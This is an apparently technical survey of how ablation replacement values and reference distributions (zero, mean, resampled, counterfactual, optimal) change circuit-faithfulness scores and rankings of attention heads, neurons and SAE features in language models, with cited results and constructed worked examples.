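Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with its value on a matched partner sentence instead of a random input, which preserves everything the two sentences share. Someone has to write the partners, though, and they need to line up token by token. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same words with "not" after "is". The extra word shifts all the later tokens, so patching by position would replace the activations at "city" with those at "a".

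Another option is to add random noise to the activation. Because the original value is still part of the sum, some information survives, depending on the size of the noise. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2-XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise with three times the normal standard deviation to the embeddings of the subject ("Eiffel Tower") reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing those embeddings with a fitted constant reduced it to 8.7%.

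They then restored the clean outputs of a few layers at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. With the fitted constant, the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the figures were 20.2% and 7.0%, so the important layers stood out much less.

That fitted constant comes from optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own method. To ablate a unit A, it uses the constant

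a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the full model's prediction on input x, M_A(x, a) is its prediction with A fixed at a, E is the average over inputs, and L is a loss. For language models they use the KL divergence between the two predictions. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The price is therefore a small training run for each unit, or for each circuit when many units are ablated together.

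### Lost information and wrong information

Li and Janson argue that replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance in two ways. It can delete information that later layers use, or it can insert wrong information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the model process the sentence as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the information in other units and make later activations incoherent. Only the harm from deletion reflects how much the model depends on the unit.

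Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs and only one unit that distinguishes them. If that unit's information disappeared, the model could do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing the unit's value with its value on the other input removes the same information, but the model then gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

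Replacing an activation with zero, its mean or a randomly resampled value removes all its information about the current input. Li and Janson call any such replacement total ablation, and prove that optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes the loss, has the lowest loss of all these methods. If a random replacement is independent of the input, its loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. They conclude that any loss above the optimum comes from spoofing, because the optimal constant has a lower loss but carries no more information about the input.

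One study compared ablation methods on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The study ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in turn. For counterfactual ablation, it took the replacement activations from a sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average loss from ablating one component | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
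|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical head or block, replacing zero with a better constant removes nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. The correlations matter more for circuits. At a correlation of 0.590, a list of the most important heads under zero ablation would differ considerably from a list under counterfactual ablation, even with the same model, task and units.

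The choice also affects whole circuits. Li and Janson ran a separate circuit search for each replacement value, selecting from the 32,491 connections they count between heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Optimal ablation had the lowest loss even though it used one constant for all token positions, while the others used a separate value at each.

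Researchers had earlier worked out a circuit for the same task by hand. It looked poor under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, where automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower than its own. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit came from a detailed study of how the model does the task.

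The main argument against optimal ablation is that it measures how well the model could do without a unit, which need not reflect how the model uses that unit. Li and Janson accept that fitted constants may bring into play mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. A fitted constant can also supply part of the answer. If every test sentence had a plural subject, the best constant for a late MLP block would include whatever raises "are", and an empty circuit could score well. (A mean over the same sentences would have this problem too.)

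### A formula for faithfulness

The effect on a comparison of levels is easiest to see when the logit difference depends linearly on the activations:

m = c + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i on the clean input, wᵢ is the change in the logit difference when that activation rises by 1, and c covers everything outside the units under study. Let rᵢ be the replacement value. If the circuit C keeps its activations and every other unit takes its replacement value, then

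m(C) = c + Σ(i in C) wᵢaᵢ + Σ(i not in C) wᵢrᵢ

and for the empty circuit

m(∅) = c + Σ(all i) wᵢrᵢ

Subtracting the second from the first cancels c and all the units outside the circuit. Doing the same for the full model gives the denominator, so

faithfulness = Σ(i in C) wᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ) / Σ(all i) wᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ)

A unit's measured contribution is its weight times the distance between its clean value and its replacement. If the two values are equal, the measured contribution is zero, even if the model could not do the task without the unit.

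The same formula covers SAE features, with the error term counted as one more unit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example that shows why the weight matters as well as the distance. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one feature raised this probability to 0.403, while zeroing another barely changed it, even though the edit was four times as large.

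Real models are not linear, but the approximation is decent for one feature at a time. In four model-SAE pairs, Guo and colleagues found that a gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. The formula is less reliable for circuit tests because they ablate thousands of units together.

### A reversal with two neurons

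The following constructed example shows that the replacement value can reverse the ranking of two levels, but not how often this happens.

A layer has two neurons, and the output is their sum, so the readout weights are (1, 1) and c is 0. The clean activation is (6, 4), the mean is (5, 1), and the activation on the counterfactual input is (2, 3). An SAE describes the same layer with two features whose directions are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), with no constant and no error. The clean activation is then

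(6, 4) = 8 × (1, 0) + 4 × (−0.5, 1)

Raising feature 1 by 1 adds 1 to the output, and raising feature 2 by 1 adds −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Under zero ablation, the features therefore contribute 8 and 2, while the neurons contribute 6 and 4. The mean activation (5, 1) corresponds to feature strengths of 5.5 and 1, so under mean ablation the features contribute (8 − 5.5) × 1 = 2.5 and (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. The counterfactual activation corresponds to feature strengths of 3.5 and 3.

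| Replacement | Neuron contributions | Feature contributions | Total | Best single neuron | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 and 4 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 1 and 3 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Counterfactual | 4 and 1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If each circuit is limited to one unit, features score highest under zero and counterfactual ablation, while neurons score highest under mean ablation. Mean ablation also changes the best neuron from neuron 1 to neuron 2. Random resampling would give the same scores as mean ablation if the draws came from the same inputs and the outputs were averaged before computing faithfulness.

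The total in each row is the same for neurons and features because both describe the same change in the layer, from the replacement to the clean activation. The two levels differ only in how they divide that change among their units. Doubling the size of the change would double every contribution without changing the scores, so the scores depend only on its direction. The change from zero to the clean activation is (6, 4), which is fairly close to the direction of feature 1. The change from the mean is (1, 3), which is closer to the direction of neuron 2.

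The mean and the counterfactual give different scores here because the mean is taken over a wider set of inputs than the pair. A mean over the pair alone would be the midpoint of its two activations, (4, 3.5). The change from that midpoint is (2, 0.5), half the change from the counterfactual, so the two rows would have the same scores.

### Sentences with opposite answers

Agreement experiments usually include both singular and plural subjects, and this makes a reversal harder to get. Suppose half the sentences are plural, and let Pᵢ and Sᵢ be a unit's average activations on plural and singular sentences. On a singular sentence the right answer is "is", so the logit difference has the opposite sign. A constant replacement that adds 1 to the score of every plural sentence therefore subtracts 1 from the score of every singular one, and the average does not move. The replacement value drops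 out of the formula:

faithfulness = Σ(i in C) wᵢ(Pᵢ − Sᵢ) / Σ(all i) wᵢ(Pᵢ − Sᵢ)

If the plural activation in the example is (6, 4) and the singular one is (2, 3), the best neuron now scores 0.80 and the best feature 0.90, whether the replacement is zero, the mean or the activation from the partner sentence. With a linear readout and a balanced test set, the choice of replacement value can't change the ranking. This may partly explain why Arora and colleagues found the same level ahead under both zero and mean ablation.

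However, equal averages can come from very different behaviour. If c is −7.5, the full model gets both sentences right by 2.5. When only neuron 1 is kept, the model still gets both right under counterfactual ablation, each by 1.5. Under zero ablation, it gets the plural sentence wrong, with a score of 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, and the singular one right, with a score of 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. Faithfulness is 0.80 under both ablations, although the zero-ablated circuit fails on every plural sentence.

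Resampling can produce the same kind of illusion. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives cases where a resampling test accepted a wrong hypothesis because the intervention improved the model on some inputs and harmed it on others, so the average loss stayed about the same.

Balanced sentences offer no protection when the later layers respond nonlinearly, or when the score counts every shift as a loss, as KL divergence does. If one replacement pushes all sentences towards "are", the average logit difference may not change, but the KL divergence will rise. Comparisons that use such scores are more sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

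### The same rule applied to different units

Only a few SAE features are active on any one token, so most are already zero. Under zero ablation, a circuit can leave out every inactive feature without changing any activations, because each feature's replacement equals its clean value. An attention head's output is a vector that is almost never zero, so leaving out a head almost always changes the residual stream. How often an MLP neuron's activation is zero depends on the model's design. In models that use ReLU, a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, but in Llama the activation is a product of several numbers and is seldom exactly zero.

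Mean ablation, unlike zero ablation, turns inactive features on slightly. A feature that is active on 2% of tokens, with a strength of 5, has a mean of 0.1, so mean ablation sets it to 0.1 even on a sentence where it should be off. One such change is trivial, but if 1,000 inactive features each lowered the logit difference by 0.002, together they would lower it by 2.0. A circuit could avoid that only by including features whose only role on this sentence is to stay off.

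Mean ablation also has an advantage for features. A feature that fires with the same strength on all English text is left out of the circuit under mean ablation but may have to be included under zero ablation. Whether zero or mean ablation favours features overall depends on how many features of each type the task involves.

The starting point of the scale can also differ. Neurons and features share an empty circuit under mean ablation but not under zero ablation, which leaves the SAE's constant b in place. Suppose the SAE in the two-neuron example has a constant of (3, 0.5), with c back at 0. The feature strengths become 4.75 and 3.5, since

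(3, 0.5) + 4.75 × (1, 0) + 3.5 × (−0.5, 1) = (6, 4)

Zeroing both neurons gives an output of 0, and zeroing both features gives 3.5. The best feature now scores 4.75 / 6.5 = 0.73, compared with 0.80 without the constant. If the neurons' empty-circuit output of 0 were used as the baseline for both levels, the same feature would score (3.5 + 4.75) / 10 = 0.83. The closer b is to the mean activation, the more zero ablation of the features resembles mean ablation, but b does not affect zero ablation of the neurons.

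Resample ablation gives the neuron and feature levels the same empty circuit if every unit at the site takes its value from the same other input, because the values then add up to that input's complete activation. Drawing a separate input for each unit removes this match. Suppose two neurons are always equal, at (0, 0) or (4, 4). Separate draws will produce (0, 4) or (4, 0) half the time. If an SAE represents the same layer with one feature in the direction (1, 1), resampling that feature can only produce the two normal states.

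In *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a method for testing interpretations by resampling, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) regard joint and separate draws as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. But they advise against sampling every unit separately, partly because researchers can always rewrite a model as an equivalent one with different units, which would change the sampling completely. Neurons and features are two such ways of writing the same layer, so separate draws are a poor choice for comparing them.

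In principle, optimal ablation seems to compare neurons and features more fairly. The constants for all the ablated neurons in an MLP block add up to one fixed vector in the block's output, and so do the constants for the ablated features. Both levels normally have so many units that either sum could be almost any vector. If researchers fit all the constants together, each level can therefore compensate for its missing units about equally well, and the remaining difference comes from the variation that the circuits keep. Nobody seems to have tried this. Li and Janson's circuits contain only attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

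### What matched pairs leave out

Apart from optimal ablation, counterfactual ablation had the lowest loss in Li and Janson's table, and a low loss can make small circuits look good. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a drawback. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, freezing every other unit at its mean over the training text.

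In early experiments, Gao and colleagues used activation patching between paired prompts instead. This made good scores much easier to get, but when they inspected the circuits, they found them unsatisfying. In one task, the model must predict whether a variable name is followed by ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string. The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name but give the variable different types, and the name changes from pair to pair.

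The model needs the name to find the line where the variable got its value. But every unit that carries only the name has the same activation in both prompts, so aᵢ − rᵢ is zero and patching the unit has no effect. Activation patching therefore left out the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token, while mean ablation had to keep it because the means were taken over many different names. Gao and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, but the example follows from how the pairs work and does not depend on their particular models.

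This omission could favour one level over another. Suppose a neuron carries both the name and the type, while an SAE has a separate feature for each. With matched pairs, the neuron circuit and the feature circuit each need one unit, but with mean ablation the feature circuit needs two. Features that separate information cleanly would then look more compact in the paired test only because the circuit can leave out one of the two features.

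### The dispute over mean ablation

Chan and colleagues prefer resampling and make three objections to zero and mean ablation. The first is that replacing an activation with zero or the mean puts the model into states it would not normally reach. For example, if a module's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle.

They also object that the effect on performance is unpredictable. In their example, a model predicts a number, and setting a certain module to its mean happens to raise the prediction. On inputs where the module plays no part in the predictions, this ablation makes them worse if they are generally too high, so the module looks important. If they are generally too low, the ablation improves them.

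Their remaining objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. In their example, a model with three modules is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but if module 2 is off, module 3 takes over and does almost as well. Setting module 2 to its mean, which is zero here, activates module 3, so module 2 appears to do nothing. A resampled value does not activate module 3, and performance falls. Optimal ablation is open to the same criticism, since the constant with the lowest loss would be one that activates module 3.

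Gao and colleagues respond that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated units, and that such states should harm performance much more often than they improve it. Unpredictable effects may add noise and worsen the average score, but seem unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. To guard against missing variation, they also ablate the circuit itself, as for a completeness score, and check that performance collapses. They say this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

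The first two replies are fairly convincing for the claim that a particular circuit is enough for a task, because unnecessary damage from the ablation makes the test harder to pass. But a comparison between levels needs the damage to be about equal on both sides. If mean ablation does more unnecessary damage to a model when features are ablated than when neurons are, features will need larger circuits and appear worse, even though each score is a conservative estimate on its own.

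The reverse test would not catch the error in the dropout example. Suppose a researcher wrongly proposes modules 1 and 3 as the circuit. This circuit passes both tests. Setting module 2 to its mean leaves performance almost intact because module 3 takes over, and ablating modules 1 and 3 destroys performance because module 2 depends on module 1.

Gao and colleagues found it much harder for a circuit to keep working when the units outside it took arbitrary values from the training text than when they took their means, and they acknowledge that full confidence will ultimately require some version of causal scrubbing. So in their models, matched pairs were the most lenient test, followed by the mean and then random resampling. The average losses in Li and Janson's table follow the same order for a different model and different units.

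### Evidence for a reversal

No published experiment seems to have reversed a ranking of heads, neurons or features by changing only the replacement value. The closest results show that, within one level, changing the value can change the size of a circuit or the answer to a narrower question.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, looked for connections in GPT-2 small that they could cut to make it write less toxic text. Of 11,611 connections between heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output, their search cut 12 with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation, for a similar effect. The average toxicity of the model's replies to toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.328 with the 12 cuts and to 0.280 with the 84. The two searches also weighted the toxic text slightly differently (0.2 for zero ablation and 0.15 for mean ablation), so the replacement value may not account for the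 whole difference.

Zero ablation had nearly the opposite effect in the models with sparse weights. The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found that it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. In GPT-2, researchers had to cut only a small number of connections to break a behaviour, which suggests that zeroing a connection does a lot of damage. A small circuit in the sparse models means that only a few units had to be kept to preserve a behaviour, which suggests that zeroing the rest does little damage. One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues' design sets about three quarters of the activations at each site to zero, so zero is a normal value in these models.

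If setting activations to zero disrupts heads severely but sparse units only slightly, switching from the mean to zero could well shift a comparison in favour of sparse features. This is still an inference from two different models and two different tasks. An experiment to test it would need to score the same head, neuron and feature circuits in one model with both values, then choose new circuits for each value, since the best units may change too.

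The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* comes closest to showing a reversal across levels. It examines which attention head contributes most to a particular SAE feature, and the answer differs between zero and mean ablation. The author sees no principled reason to prefer the zero-ablation answer. The result comes from one model and one layer. The author also suspects, with less confidence, that claims about feature circuits are generally more sensitive to the replacement value than claims about heads, because the features are computed from head outputs that are already sensitive to it.

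## Choosing the inputs that supply means and resampled activations

Mean ablation and resample ablation both draw replacement activations from a set of inputs called the reference distribution. A neuron's mean over a hundred agreement sentences can differ greatly from its mean over a million words of web text. Miller and colleagues give the general rule that these ablations delete the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve the information that is constant across it. A circuit has to supply only what the ablation deletes, so the reference inputs partly determine what task the circuit must perform.

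*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines circuit evaluation relative to a "patching setting", which specifies what the ablation replaces and where the replacement values come from.

### Three reference distributions for agreement

Suppose the clean sentence is "The parents". The replacement values could come from the matched partner "The parent", from short agreement sentences with many different subjects, or from general web text. The table gives invented activations for four units at the last token. (For the head, the number is the size of its output along one direction.)

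| Unit | "The parents" | "The parent" | Mean over agreement sentences | Mean over web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for plural subjects | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Feature for family words | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Feature for "a verb may come next" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Head with the same output on all text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Leaving a unit out of the circuit has no effect if its replacement equals its clean value. With the matched pair, only the plural neuron changes, so the circuit needs only that neuron. The mean over agreement sentences can add the family-word feature, because most of the other subjects are not family words. The mean over web text can also add the verb feature, because most words there do not come just before a verb. Only zero ablation could add the head.

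Replacing a unit's activation can affect the score only if the activation changes, but a change doesn't guarantee an effect. If the verb feature raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally, it has no direct effect on the logit difference, whatever value replaces its activation. The feature would matter if the score were the probability of the right verb, or if later neurons responded to the subject's number only when the feature was active.

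Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the apple. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it only needs to cover how the model picks the right name. The second recommendation assumes means taken from sentences of the same kind. A mean over web text would remove much of the evidence that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit would probably be closer to the one from zero ablation.

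Means can also come from the corrupted inputs alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with means over the corrupted inputs. For agreement, the result would depend on how singular and plural sentences are split between the clean and corrupted inputs. If every clean sentence were plural and every corrupted one singular, the mean would be a "singular" activation, and mean ablation would work much like swapping in the activation from the partner sentence.

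A wider reference distribution could enlarge feature circuits more than head circuits. In "The secretaries near the cars", one head might copy the subject's number, its meaning and the fact that it is a noun to the position before the verb. The head circuit would need this one head with all three reference distributions. If an SAE has a separate feature for each piece of information, the feature circuit might need one feature with matched pairs, two with agreement means and three with web-text means. No study seems to have counted heads, neurons and features under all three distributions.

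### Information that changes together

A narrow reference distribution can also make it impossible to tell two kinds of information apart. In "The parents" and "The parent", the subject is also the most recent noun, so a neuron that tracks the number of the most recent noun would look like one that tracks the number of the subject. Comparing "The secretaries near the cars" with "The secretary near the cars" separates the two, because the subject changes number while the most recent noun stays plural.

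Mueller and colleagues swapped activations between sums to test whether a Llama model represents the carried 1 in two-digit addition. When they chose partner sums that differed in the carry, they seemed to find this representation at the last token in the middle layers. But in these pairs the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry. When they chose partner sums at random, the test failed completely. They concluded that the model was probably representing the tens digit.

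The benchmark provides eight kinds of partner for every indirect-object sentence, and three of them show how much the choice matters. The original sentence begins with Nick and John at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", so the right answer is "John".

| Partner sentence | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| After Nick and John …, Bob offered | No name is repeated, so there is no right answer | The two names in the first clause |
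| After Max and Fred …, Max offered | All the names | The position of the repeated name |
| After Nick and John …, John offered | The repeated name, so the answer becomes "Nick" | The two names in the first clause |

If a head detects only which position in the first clause holds the repeated name, using the Max and Fred sentence as the partner would not change the head's activation, so the head could be left out of the circuit. Using either of the other partners would change its activation.

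Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". In their circuit experiments, they use the Bob sentence, which they call the ABC counterfactual. Miller and colleagues also use ABC sentences, but theirs replace all three names. The activation of a unit that represents only the two names in the first clause therefore changes under Miller and colleagues' ablation but stays constant under Mueller and colleagues' ablation.

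### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues did the main study of these effects, varying the tests applied to published circuits. Their primary example is the hand-built circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues published that circuit in 2023 and described it as a set of attention heads and connections at particular token positions.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the heads outside it with their means at each position. They computed the means from ABC sentences, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the template and still contain three names, but they remove the original names and the information about which one appears twice. They then divided the ablated model's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting the empty circuit's score, and got 87%.

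Miller and colleagues got quite different scores for the same circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablating connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Resampling from ABC sentences instead of using their mean | Lower (statistically significant for heads but not for connections) |
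| Ablating at every token position | Lower |
| Taking the mean over more ABC sentences | Higher |
| Testing only sentences in the order "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |

A score above 100% means that the ablated model prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because ablating connections at specific positions is the test that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. They suggest that another test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different account of how GPT-2 does the task.

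The results for resampling and for the number of ABC sentences are consistent, because mean ablation with one reference sentence is the same as resample ablation. With a few sentences, the mean still contains information about particular names, which may push the model towards particular wrong answers. Averaging over more sentences removes this information. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, so their test was probably somewhere between resampling and a true mean.

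Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One is in a four-layer attention-only model and predicts the variable name that comes next in a Python function's documentation. When they ablated connections, it did significantly better with means than with resampled activations.

Their other case is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The partner prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Ablating the whole model to its mean left an accuracy of roughly 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. Resampling the whole model gave 0%, because the replacement activations carried a wrong answer every time, and the circuit scored 0% as well. (The researchers who found it were looking for the place where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so Miller and colleagues don't count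 this against them.)

The choice of replacement sentences can also change a circuit's score on subject-verb agreement. Suppose that plural and singular sentences each have an average logit difference of 4.0 in favour of the right verb, and that a circuit restores 75% of what the ablation removes. If all replacements come from sentences with the opposite number, the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated, scores −4.0 and the circuit scores −4.0 + 0.75 × 8.0 = 2.0. If the replacements come from random agreement sentences, half of them have the right number by chance, so the empty circuit averages about 0 and the circuit scores 3.0. Dividing the circuit's score by the full model's 4.0, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 50% with opposite-number replacements and 75% with random ones. Subtracting the empty circuit's score from both scores before dividing gives 75% in both cases.

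### A compiled model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so Miller and colleagues also studied two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One program reverses a sequence, and the other outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the second program outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

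In the x-counting model, the attention head in the second layer uses its connection from the input only for the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Each position has the same encoding in every input, so resampling replaces the encoding with an identical copy, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Zero ablation removes the encoding, so the circuit has to include the connection.

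How a researcher computes the mean would matter here too. A separate mean for each position would preserve the encoding exactly, but a single mean over all positions would replace the third token's encoding with an average across the sequence, so the circuit would need the connection again.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used both compiled models to test three automatic discovery methods. Their own method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes connections that have little effect. Another learns on-off switches by gradient descent, and the third ranks heads by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. All three used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered the true circuit, which Conmy and colleagues had defined by zero ablation.

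Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the connections the model needs under resampling. They also modified the other two methods to ablate connections, as ACDC already did, instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly in both models. ACDC's improvement presumably came from the new definition alone, so its earlier errors are weak evidence of how well it finds circuits.

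### Finding circuits with means and scoring them with counterfactuals

Mueller and colleagues tested a similar mismatch in real language models. They ran attribution patching on the connections between components, replacing activations once with means and once with activations from counterfactual inputs. They then scored all the circuits with counterfactual ablation. The table gives the benchmark's measure of distance from the full model, so lower is better.

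| Model and task | Found with means | Found with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, indirect objects | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, arithmetic | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, easy science questions | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, hard science questions | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, average | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The gap in the Llama average is less reliable than it looks, because it shrinks on the benchmark's private test set, where the scores are about 0.13 and 0.11. This is mainly because means do slightly better than counterfactuals on the easy science questions. The large gap in GPT-2 remains.

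Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with counterfactual ablation to score higher than those found with mean ablation, partly because the counterfactual circuits were selected under conditions closer to those of the test. They add that counterfactuals locate the relevant distinction more precisely, which would be an advantage under any test. Their main scores can't separate these explanations because every test uses counterfactual ablation. Scoring both sets of circuits with mean ablation as well would show whether the order reverses.

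One result from the benchmark supports the matching explanation. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to do the indirect-object task using a known circuit, so they could measure directly how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, means scored 0.78 and counterfactuals 0.73. Means therefore did no worse when there was no ablation test to match, though the difference is small and comes from one small model.

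A mismatch doesn't always lower a circuit's score. The benchmark has another score that rewards high performance instead of closeness to the full model. On the indirect-object task, circuits found with means scored higher by this measure than those found with counterfactuals in Llama 3.1 (0.98 against 0.85) and Qwen-2.5 (0.71 against 0.26), but lower in GPT-2 (0.29 against 1.20).

Later results do not settle the question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams, again scored only with counterfactuals. The only results labelled as using means are those from the original benchmark. One team noticed that some connections score positive on some samples of a task's inputs and negative on others, so even the choice of sample can determine whether a connection is scored as helpful or harmful.

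The benchmark doesn't show whether a mismatch does more harm at some levels of description than at others. Its only circuits of finer units consist of single output coordinates, and Mueller and colleagues used only counterfactuals to find them.

### How much the circuits themselves change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared circuits found with different replacements, including on agreement. They treat the importance of a connection as an average over pairs of clean and corrupted inputs:

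importance = E[ output with the connection's corrupted value − output with its clean value ]

Researchers who choose corrupted inputs in different ways are estimating different quantities, so their results could disagree even with unlimited data.

The table shows three of the circuits found for each task in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. In the "later year" task, the model must complete a date range with a year after the one in the prompt.

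| Replacement | Later year | Indirect objects | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner sentence | 16 connections, 20% error | 7 connections, 69% error | 25 connections, 75% error |
| Mean | 28 connections, 19% error | 7 connections, 72% error | 24 connections, 73% error |
| Mean at each position | 33 connections, 41% error | 6 connections, 82% error | 22 connections, 73% error |

The overlap scores that Méloux and colleagues report imply that, in the later-year task, the circuit found with means contains all 16 connections of the circuit found with partner sentences, plus 12 more. This is expected if partner sentences hold more information constant. For indirect objects, the scores imply that the circuit found with position-wise means shares only two connections with each of the others.

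The three agreement circuits are almost the same. All 24 connections found with ordinary means are among the 25 found with partner sentences, as are 21 of the 22 found with position-wise means. The sentences are simple, and the partners differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, so the different replacements may have little else to delete. But these circuits failed to match the full model on about three quarters of the inputs, so their similarity is weak evidence that the choice of replacement is harmless for circuits that work.

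The overlap between circuits also varies when the reference distribution stays the same. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same datasets, two circuits shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. A difference between circuits found with means and circuits found with partner sentences is meaningful only if it exceeds this variation.

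Circuits with different parts can do the same job. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task, using words from four frequency bands. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But the connections specific to one band usually helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on agreement showed the same pattern. So in these models, finding a circuit on one set of words and testing it on another did little harm.

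*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies the circuits that protein models use to detect repeated segments in sequences. It uses several kinds of corrupted sequence, finding each circuit with one kind and testing it with the others. It concludes that the kind of corruption affects the circuit's size more than it affects the underlying mechanism. This is reassuring for someone studying how the model works, but it does not help in comparing neurons with features, because that comparison often depends on which circuit is smaller.

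The choice of test sentences can affect a circuit's faithfulness score more than whether they match the sentences used to find the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 that keep 5% of the connections. Circuits found on sentences in the order "Mary and John … John" scored −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the order "John and Mary … John". Circuits found on the "John and Mary" order scored −0.25 on the "Mary and John" order and 0.12 on their own. Both sets of circuits scored higher on the "John and Mary" sentences, as in Miller and colleagues' results, and the circuits found on those sentences scored lower on them than the others did. All these scores are close to zero, so none of the circuits explains much.

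### Using the same pairing at every level

A fair comparison of heads, neurons and features should use the same reference distribution to find and test circuits at every level. If researchers choose features with matched pairs and neurons with means, then test both with matched pairs, the neuron circuits may score worse just because of the mismatch.

Even when every level has the same mismatch between selection and test, it may lower faithfulness more at some levels than at others. In the earlier example, a neuron carries both a variable's name and its type, and an SAE has a feature for each. Suppose that under mean ablation the type contributes 3 to the logit difference and the name contributes 1. Selection with matched pairs leaves out the name feature. When the circuits are then tested with mean ablation, the neuron has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1, but the type feature alone has 3/4 = 0.75.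 If selection had also used mean ablation, the feature circuit would have included both features and reached 1, with one more unit.

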